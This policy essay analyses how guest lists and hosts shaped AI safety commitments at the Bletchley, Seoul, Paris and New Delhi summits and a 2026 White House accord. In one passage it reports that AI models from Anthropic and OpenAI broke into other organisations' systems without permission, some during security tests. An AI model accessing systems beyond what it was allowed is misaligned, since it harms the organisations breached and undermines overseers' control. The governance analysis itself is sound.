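Some companies would rather accept an awkward clause than be missing from the list. One of Wei's interviewees gave "to look good" as a motive for companies that engage with policymakers. When the Seoul commitments came out, the chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said she was "thrilled to join the other global AI players", according to the UK government. Such statements are common in press releases, so this is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which records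 that additional organisations had joined by February 2025. Their decision to join after the ceremony suggests that they valued being on the list, although customers or governments may have pressed them to sign.

An event's prestige can change the result in the five-company example. If it raises the fourth company's limit from 4 to 5, an agreement with four signatories scores 450, the same as one with three. If it raises the limit to 6, the four-signatory agreement scores 540. A host with a prestigious enough event might therefore get both more signatories and a stricter text.

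This probably works best on lesser-known companies. A summit on frontier AI without OpenAI or Google would embarrass the host more than the absent company, so the leading developers keep their bargaining power. Politicians can be susceptible to prestige too. Experts in seven of Wei's interviews were concerned about the influence of status, and one said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". A minister who is eager to be seen with a CEO is in a poor position to insist on terms the company dislikes.

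### Where safety frameworks came from

The idea of a safety framework went from one company's policy to an international pledge in about eight months. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of helping someone create dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The policy defined the next level of safeguards in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar policies and these would become industry standards or inform laws.

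That same month, the British technology secretary asked leading developers for their safety policies ahead of Bletchley, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). Anthropic replied in a letter of 5 October, and its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first among the nine areas the government had asked about. According to the government's October paper, this meant that companies should set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Both the approach and its name clearly resemble Anthropic's policy.

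Officials seem more likely to have already known about the idea than to have adopted it within a few weeks of Anthropic's announcement. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had introduced the concept earlier in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes Anthropic's September policy as the first pilot. Anthropic made the idea respectable by showing that a leading developer would adopt it, but did not invent it alone.

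By the Seoul summit of May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Seoul commitments drew on all three frameworks and required every signatory to have one. The commitments kept the central idea of tying safeguards to thresholds unchanged, and each company still wrote its own framework.

The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) differs from the British paper in several ways. It omits Anthropic's numbered safety levels and lets companies define their thresholds by estimates of risk or other factors instead of by what a model can do. It is also firmer about stopping, replacing the British paper's preparations to pause with an outright promise not to proceed.

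The text became softer on outside scrutiny. The British paper had suggested that companies tell the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before deploying it. At Seoul they agreed to share more detailed information with trusted bodies "as appropriate". The British paper had also recommended external verification, but the Seoul signatories only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". One would expect roughly this result if sixteen companies had to consent. But the British paper was a list of options that no company had to adopt, so it could be more ambitious than a promise.

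The idea may have spread simply because it was the best one available. It came partly from a nonprofit, which had no product to protect. Anthropic's competitors had no reason to flatter it, yet 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many other industries also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept.

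Even at the time, the British paper warned that the science of testing was too immature for companies to define a set of tests that would reliably detect every risk. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in 2026, reporting that its thresholds had been far more ambiguous in practice than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either.

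*Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of the British guidance with Anthropic's policy by the think tank IAPS, also suggested putting numbers on the thresholds. For example, a model might reach Anthropic's fourth safety level if its risk before safeguards exceeded 0.01 per cent a year. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged that none of the companies' policies was close to adequate, and called independent risk assessments a glaring omission from the government's requests. That is a little harsh on the government, which did recommend outside evaluators, but it had not asked companies to let anyone else decide whether the overall risk was acceptable.

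The framework was probably one of the best ideas available to a government that wanted companies to sign something within months. Companies would not have agreed that quickly to an independent assessor with the power to block a release, whatever the merits of the idea. So the guest list seems to explain why companies set their own thresholds better than it explains why thresholds exist at all. Papers showing which alternatives British and Korean officials considered, and why they dropped them, would help settle this.

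Either way, the idea now extends beyond those originally invited. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish such frameworks, according to Anthropic.

### Regulatory capture

The worry behind all this is usually called *regulatory capture*, the steering of public rules towards the interests of the industry they are meant to govern. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. A few companies each gain a lot, while the cost is spread so thinly over their customers that hardly anyone finds it worth fighting. Later writers added the opposite case, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it.

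It is easy to make this accusation and hard to prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, Carpenter argued that anyone alleging capture should do three things:

1. Set out what the public interest requires, in a form that other people could dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted to get it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

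A rule that suits an industry does not pass this test by itself, since a sensible rule might suit the industry as well.

Wei and colleagues used a similar definition. In January and February 2024, they interviewed two current or former congressional staffers, five researchers and ten representatives of civil society, four of them European. One of the interviews was with a group. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in the most interviews, followed by advocacy (13), influence through academia (10), the management of information (9), and status and the media (7 each).

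Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They mainly feared weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, which was Stigler's concern, and one of those three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The experts also disagreed about what regulation was for, which makes even Carpenter's first step difficult. They named 14 different goals, and only preventing harm had broad support, in 15 interviews.

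Wei and colleagues cited White House pledges and Anthropic's policy as examples of agenda-setting, but added that such self-regulation can be beneficial. They also reported that a top aide to Senator Schumer went to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at his first AI forum. This may not reflect the aide's influence, since one of the two was presumably Bill Gates, whom a senator might well invite without prompting from a former aide.

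The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but weaker evidence of what companies achieved. The sample was small and not random, the table may have influenced participants' answers, and an expert's opinion that a channel is important doesn't show that it changed a policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reached a more alarming conclusion by a different method. They took 100 news articles published around the time of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture. The most common patterns involved either narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, or companies getting around existing laws. These patterns are worth knowing about, but a company that says regulation stifles innovation has only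 tried to influence policy. To call that capture by Carpenter's test, one would also have to show that the company succeeded and that the public lost out.

The same test is hard to apply to the Seoul commitments because there was no earlier rule for the companies to weaken. The nearest thing to a baseline is probably the British paper of October 2023. Compared with that paper, the commitments are softer on outside scrutiny and firmer on stopping. Calling the softer terms capture would require evidence that the companies asked for them.

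## Did the AI summits agree different things when different people came?

The four international AI summits since 2023 come closest to an experiment in how guest lists affect what is agreed. About 150 people attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 in February 2026. Over that period, the main subject moved from severe risks to access, jobs and investment. This shift does not show that longer guest lists diluted the discussion of safety, because the lead host also changed each time, elections brought new governments to Britain and the United States, and most of the extra guests had no access to the people who settled the text.

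| Summit | Guests | Main topics | What states signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 people, by invitation | Misuse, loss of control, sudden leaps in capability | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | None among the main AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders online, ministers in person | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU; ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China |
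| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people, with over 100 countries represented | Public services, work, culture, trust, global governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: 61 countries | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 recorded participants, open to the public | Access, skills, growth, energy, science | New Delhi Declaration: 91 countries and organisations | None among the main AI powers |

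### Two rooms at Bletchley Park

The subject of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park seems to have shaped the guest list more than the reverse. The British government published five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023, and the first three were explicitly about frontier AI, according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Matt Clifford, who was helping to organise the event, described the guest list about a month later.

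The first day consisted of eight roundtables. Ministers or officials chaired four, people from research institutes and nonprofits chaired the other four, and company executives chaired none. Three roundtables covered misuse, leaps in capability and loss of control, and a fourth covered harms to society, such as election disruption and inequality. The other four discussed what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do.

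Some conclusions were bolder than one might expect with so many companies invited. Participants in the discussion on loss of control thought it might be suitable to restrict some frontier development more tightly, or even to pause it. Those in the discussion on developers concluded that company policies were only a baseline and did not replace government regulation. Both points are in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that officials went over with the chairs.

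The second day was much smaller. In one session, leading AI companies, governments, academics and civil society discussed testing models before release, The National (2023) reported. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. Every company except France's Mistral was American or American-owned. Across the whole summit, half of the industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

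By then the states had already signed their text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but it also covers bias, privacy, fairness and the needs of developing countries. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said it stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun". That breadth probably helped persuade 28 countries to agree, including Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia. New Zealand was also invited but did not join until October 2024.

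### China on the second day

Hawks in the governing Conservative Party opposed inviting China. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his team felt that an agreement without Chinese support would mean far less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the declaration. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on leaps in capability, and Alibaba and Tencent were on the UK government's guest list.

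On the second day, Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. But his ministry said a day later that he had attended a ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). China did not back the testing plan, and the ministry would not say why. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent appears among the companies in that session.

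Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions where like-minded countries were working together. Reuters also suggested that protocol played a part, since Wu was junior to the other participants. It is unclear whether China turned the testing plan down or whether Britain ever seriously offered it. China signed the wider group's description of the risks but was not part of the narrower group that agreed what to do about some of them.

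### The complaint about who was missing

The UK government (2023) had added the list of confirmed organisations to its summit page by 31 October, the day before the summit opened. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, the main British federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Other signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

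The letter argued that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most, and that its focus on remote risks suited the companies that build frontier systems and want to shape the rules. It called on leaders to discuss harms such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants and biometric surveillance, and to give the people most exposed to them an "equal seat at the table".

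The guest list supports only part of this. It includes the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which all work on present-day harms, as well as the Mozilla Foundation. But it includes no trade union, a strange omission given that the summit's host expected AI to transform the economy. If the government had published the list a few weeks earlier, the letter's organisers could have made this narrower and stronger complaint, and officials would have had time to invite a union.

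Some invited groups were unhappy as well. After the states signed the declaration, 11 of the organisations attending issued their own letter criticising the focus on future risks, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. The AI Now Institute published a joint statement in which civil society groups called for enforceable rules instead of voluntary measures.

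Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, was one of three civil society participants on the second day, according to the institute. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told the leaders and executives that she was one of "woefully few" such voices in the room. She spoke mainly about the concentration of power. She argued that companies were trying to make AI more capable by increasing its scale, and that this increased demand for chips, cloud computing and data that only a few firms control.

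Kak welcomed the plan for independent testing before release but said it would be fragile until lawmakers wrote it into regulation. She wanted real consequences when tests revealed harms, and she hoped the next summits would bring together people who represented a broader public.

Her remarks had little visible effect on the summit's documents. The chair's summary says in one sentence that participants discussed market concentration and monopoly, and the statement on testing does not mention the subject. The states had agreed the declaration the day before she spoke, so it could not have reflected her remarks.

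### Clifford's defence

Clifford had answered similar complaints on X in October. He acknowledged that start-ups and investors wanted to come, but said the summit was about frontier risk, so the companies there should be those "building the most powerful models", UKTN reported. He denied that this would let big companies "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He said developers of potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate, according to Tech Monitor.

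Critics replied that he was leaving out useful knowledge. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capital investor, told Tech Monitor that excluding prominent start-ups risked decisions being made without people on the front line. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which works on AI standards, warned of a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry".

Clifford was right that a summit about frontier models needs the companies that build them, but his criterion does not describe the actual list very well. The industry entries included Sony, Salesforce, the defence company Helsing and the trade body techUK, none of them known for building the most powerful models. UKTN classed 18 of the 34 technology companies as larger, established firms, so smaller companies seem to have got more places than Clifford implied. The criterion fits the second day's ten companies much better.

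Clifford's point about scrutiny is less convincing, because a company can attend a meeting without anyone examining it closely. Participants did press developers to improve and publish their safety policies, and those at the roundtable on developers wanted this done within months. Yet most of the second day's scrutiny had to come from governments, and the host had announced a week earlier that it would not rush to regulate. Anyone who wanted the companies questioned hard would have invited more independent experts. Clifford also cited the small venue, but Bletchley Park had room for a few more people on the second day.

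Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, offered a more practical defence, saying the alternative was "nothing at all". He still wanted later summits to broaden the conversation to keep the existing tech giants from capturing it.

### Seoul kept the small group

Britain and South Korea held a follow-up summit in May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met online and adopted the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries and the EU had attended the smaller session on testing at Bletchley.

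The declaration included innovation and inclusivity alongside safety and called for a wider network of AI safety institutes, according to Ritchie and colleagues. On the second day, 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate ministers' statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but signed neither text, though Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, joined the companies' commitments on safety frameworks.

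Seoul had the narrowest leaders' session of the four summits and got the most demanding company pledges, which fits the idea that small groups can agree on more. But the companies came from several continents, not just the West, and could build on existing safety frameworks. Britain was also still a host and the Biden administration was still in office, so a broader leaders' session might have secured the same pledges.

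Civil society groups welcomed the emphasis on safety research and scientific cooperation but were still concerned about who dominated the field, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*.

### Paris opened up, and two governments refused

France changed both the guest list and the subject. The summit's steering committee and working groups included civil society and researchers, though their influence varied and access to the main summit was restricted, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). More than 1,000 people took part, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). Computer Weekly listed five areas of work: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. None focused specifically on severe risks from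 frontier models, which had taken up three of Bletchley's roundtables.

The statement that followed promised an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. Sixty-one countries, including China, signed it, according to *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that AI must stay free of ideological bias, DW reported. Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign the summit's statement. A government spokesman said Britain agreed with much of the text, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Its concerns were about national security and global governance, according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement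 undermines credibility* (2025).

Both governments were at the summit, so their refusals can have had little to do with being left out. Vance's speech reflected the change of president three weeks earlier. But that change doesn't explain why France, the host, had already turned the agenda away from frontier risk, since officials could hardly have organised five areas of work in three weeks.

### New Delhi let the public in

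The Indian summit of February 2026 was the first that people could attend without an invitation. India also set up working groups and expert groups beforehand and accredited civil society events, according to Hickok and colleagues. Their own event drew more than 400 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society.

But civil society could not attend on the day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Alanoca and Okolo reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, also pointed out that the summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. A host can keep people away through its choice of dates as well as its invitations. Nelson made these remarks on the only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

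Eighty-eight countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration by 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to the Indian ministry's count in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed, and New Delhi had more endorsers than any of the other summits.

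The wording helps to explain why, because it gave governments little to fear from signing. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is organised around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. It mostly "takes note of" voluntary platforms and principles. In the full text, the word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The closest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", recognises the importance of security and of industry-led measures.

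### What companies promised in New Delhi

The companies' pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, came out on 19 February. The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists seven international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket) as participants. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the same Indian developers but omits Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes xAI or any Chinese company.

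They made two promises:

1. They would study how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
2. They would improve the testing of AI in languages and cultural settings that developers have tended to neglect, especially in developing countries.

Both are useful. A government deciding how to retrain workers would benefit from knowing which tasks they already give to chatbots, and a safety test that works only in English is weak evidence of how a model behaves in Tamil. Outsiders can also easily check at least whether a report has been published.

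The New Delhi commitments are much weaker limits on dangerous AI than the earlier pledges on independent testing at Bletchley and risk thresholds in Seoul. Nothing in them would stop a company from releasing a model. Companies can also choose their own evaluation tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, so a developer could run one modest test in a few languages and claim to have complied.

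The first promise also required little new work from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both published studies in 2025 of how people used their chatbots. The second may have required more work from the international companies than from the Indian ones, which already build models for Indian languages.

The commitments in India were probably softer because the host asked for something different, although the companies may also have become less willing once Washington turned against regulation. The guest list does not explain the change well, since all seven international companies had signed the stricter commitments in Seoul less than two years before. The Indian developers may have suggested the promise of more attention to Indian languages, since they would presumably benefit from it. But the Indian government wanted it too, so the developers' presence does not show that it was their idea.

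*India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported two reactions to the summit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called the existence of any commitments "a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less pleased. He said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but that none of it reached the official outcome.

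### Did the guests change the agenda, or did the hosts?

The later summits moved away from frontier risk, but their texts mostly don't reflect what the new guests wanted, which suggests that wider guest lists didn't cause the shift. The unions and rights groups that complained about Bletchley wanted leaders to deal with dismissal by algorithm, surveillance and discrimination. On work, New Delhi's declaration covers training people for an AI economy but not protecting them from unfair dismissal. Hickok and colleagues found that it also failed to address human rights.

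Brazil had a much better position than any campaign group and still got little. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva came to New Delhi to argue for a multilateral approach, in which governments make rules together through bodies such as the United Nations. India was a natural ally, and the two countries signed agreements on minerals and digital technology. But Dias (2026) points out in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that neither "multilateralism" nor the UN appears in the declaration. Lula reportedly hesitated to sign it, but Brazil endorsed it in the end.

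This is good evidence that an invitation, even to a head of state, is not enough. Why Brazil failed is less certain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, during the summit. India may have dropped the UN from the text to keep the United States on board, or it may never have wanted to say much about the UN. Successive drafts would help show which explanation is right.

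Some of Bletchley's guests also made suggestions that did not reach the New Delhi Declaration. The chair's summary records these suggestions, which were that companies might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, that governments should test models during training, and that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The participants agreed to return to them at later summits. The proposals that succeeded at Bletchley, a scientific report and a plan for testing, already had the support of Sunak's government. Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute the week before and had called an international statement on the risks a priority.

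The United States is the clearest comparison because it attended every time. It signed at Bletchley under President Biden and refused in Paris under President Trump, which points to the change of government as the reason. But a year later the Trump administration signed a different text in New Delhi. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. Britain also signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi, with a Labour government in office for both of the last two decisions.

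China, by contrast, signed the broad declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the Bletchley testing plan or the Seoul texts, which came from narrower groups or dealt more closely with safety. Perhaps China prefers texts about inclusion and development, or perhaps it dislikes joining agreements that a group of American allies has already shaped. The summits don't show which explanation is right, because the safety texts usually came from the narrower groups.

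Hosts did not get everything they wanted either. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports that India broadened the conversation, but many of its priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives instead of firm political commitments. The guest list probably mattered most here, because India settled for a text that required very little in order to get the signatures of the United States, China and about 90 others.

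Companies may also influence summits in ways that an invitation list would not reveal. The AI Now Institute describes each summit as a tussle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry. Executives had urged Sunak to lead a summit months before anyone sent out invitations. By the New Delhi summit, the hosts had their own reasons to please companies. Nolan reported that an Indian minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. A government hoping for that much investment may soften its requests to companies before they ask it to.

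The hosts' aims seem to explain most of the change in subject, and changes of government explain some of the refusals. The need for many signatures helps explain the weak wording. The long public guest lists probably had the least effect, but these summits are a poor test of what wider participation could achieve, because none of them gave the extra guests a real share in the drafting.

### Geneva, June 2027

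Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, announced the dates in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking for about 40 countries, he called for AI governance that was "genuinely multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) also covered the speech. Switzerland wants the summit to address developing countries' participation and connect rule-making with science and practical uses.

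The Swiss government set out its plans for the 2027 Geneva summit in August, with a budget of nearly 6 million francs. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the CERN physics laboratory, will run the preparations (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Preparatory events have begun under an official "Road to Geneva" label, including one in Lausanne in September that brought together the region's digital security and trust sector (ICTjournal, *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates says it will co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, though Hickok and colleagues noted in March that nobody had confirmed this.

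Alanoca and Okolo warned that visas and hotel bills in Geneva could keep people from poorer countries away. They asked the organisers to pay for those who need help and to include civil society when designing the agenda. If Switzerland does this and still produces a text as weak as New Delhi's, the blame will seem to lie less with the host and more with the governments whose signatures it needs.

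## Who wrote and who signed the White House accord of 2026?

Outsiders mostly had to guess who wrote the texts of the international summits. The White House accord of September 2026 is easier to study because Semafor and Politico found people who could describe the drafting, and Axios obtained the guest list. Eight weeks earlier, the administration had consulted some of the same companies about a different safety text, which allows a rough comparison.

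### Four developers and a testing plan

In June 2026 Trump ordered his cybersecurity officials to develop tests of how well American frontier models could hack critical software. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traced the government's worries to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. Besides making requests of companies that summer, the administration put export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

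The tests would be voluntary. The administration would ask companies to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic's models did this during security tests in which the company had wrongly told them they had no internet access.

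On 4 August, staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were due to meet Trump's advisers. SiliconANGLE, citing The Information, reported that they could review a draft of the testing framework with the Office of the National Cyber Director. Other companies may have attended, since SiliconANGLE named these four only as examples. The reported names do not include xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any outside researcher.

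It is unclear how much the four companies could have changed. The White House had announced the day before the meeting that the testing details were finished, so the meeting sounds more like a briefing than a negotiation. The White House did not say whether it would publish those details. Governments have good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers might learn from them. Those reasons apply less to the rules about who submits what, and when.

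### The guests at lunch

Isenstadt and Curi published the list of acceptances on the morning of 29 September. It had 31 confirmed guests, of whom they named 29. Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, may be the other two.

| Group | Guests |
|---|---|
| Companies that develop large AI models | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jeff Bezos (Amazon), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
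| Chip makers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron), Lisa Su (AMD), Hock Tan (Broadcom) |
| Other companies | Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks), Brandon Rahbar Daniels (Exiger), Bill McDermott (ServiceNow), Shyam Sankar and the chief executive of Palantir |
| Investors | Brad Gerstner (Altimeter), Chamath Palihapitiya (Social Capital), David Sacks (Craft Ventures) |
| Officials | Scott Bessent, Sean Cairncross, Jay Clayton, Jared Isaacman, Michael Kratsios, Howard Lutnick, Will Scharf, JD Vance, Richard Walters, Susie Wiles |

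Nobody on the list came from a university, a trade union, a rights group or a consumer group. Johnson was the only member of Congress, so the senators who had been negotiating an AI bill that month were not included. The list also had no auditors and nobody from the nonprofits that test frontier models, although the accord's main promises would include hiring an outside auditor or evaluator.

The invitations to developers and chip makers are easy to explain. Those to the three investors are not, since their firms don't build frontier models, though Sacks had been the White House's AI czar. Palantir, mainly a software company, got two places while every developer got one. Political access could plausibly explain some of these invitations.

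It can't have been a strict requirement, though, because Amodei was invited. Basu called him a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Although the administration disliked this leading developer's views, it seems not to have wanted to hold the lunch without him. Access probably matters more for guests whose absence no one would notice.

### How Meta's draft became the accord

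*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the Semafor article that broke the story, reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson. They sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. He sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests, as Stan recounted.

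Gold cited one source familiar with the matter and had confirmation from two others. Politico's reporters spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

That is fairly good evidence for a story about a private negotiation. But the two outlets may have shared some sources, and the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate Zuckerberg's role, either to give him credit or to blame him for a weak text. Zuckerberg himself told reporters that "the leaders" had drafted the principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accounts could both be true if he wrote the first version and others edited it.

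It is also unclear whether Zuckerberg or Johnson first raised the idea. If Johnson did, the draft was partly a response to a politician's request, so calling it Meta's initiative would be misleading. Johnson liked the result, and after the lunch he stood beside Trump and presented it as a voluntary "statement of principles".

Zuckerberg had also contacted Trump about regulation before the state dinner. In early September he reportedly called him about a proposed AI regulator, according to Constantin (2026) in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. The administration was considering two models for the regulator, and industry would have run it under either. So Zuckerberg did not have to talk the White House out of a government-run regulator at the end of the month.

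The whole process took about a week, from the dinner to the signatures, which left the other executives little time to rewrite the draft.

### Four layers of controls

The text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It became the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because Trump signed an order the same day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The text fits on one page, and the signatures are on a second.

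It begins with the belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should then have four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quoted at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
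2. An internal team has the power to check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

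The accord's most specific passage is about hacking, and recent incidents explain it better than the guest list does. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Almost anyone drafting a safety pledge that month would have mentioned the problem.

The four layers closely resemble how large American companies check their accounts, with internal financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from all of them. Meta already had a similar structure for privacy. Its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, required an independent privacy committee of the board, compliance officers and an outside assessor. The resemblance fits the reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft,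 but it only weakly supports them because many corporate lawyers would have come up with the same structure.

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against published standards, and a regulator can punish auditors who do the job badly. The accord has neither safeguard. Its auditors check whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer intended to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons before release, it would pass the audit by asking all 50, even if 50 questions were far too few to detect a dangerous model.

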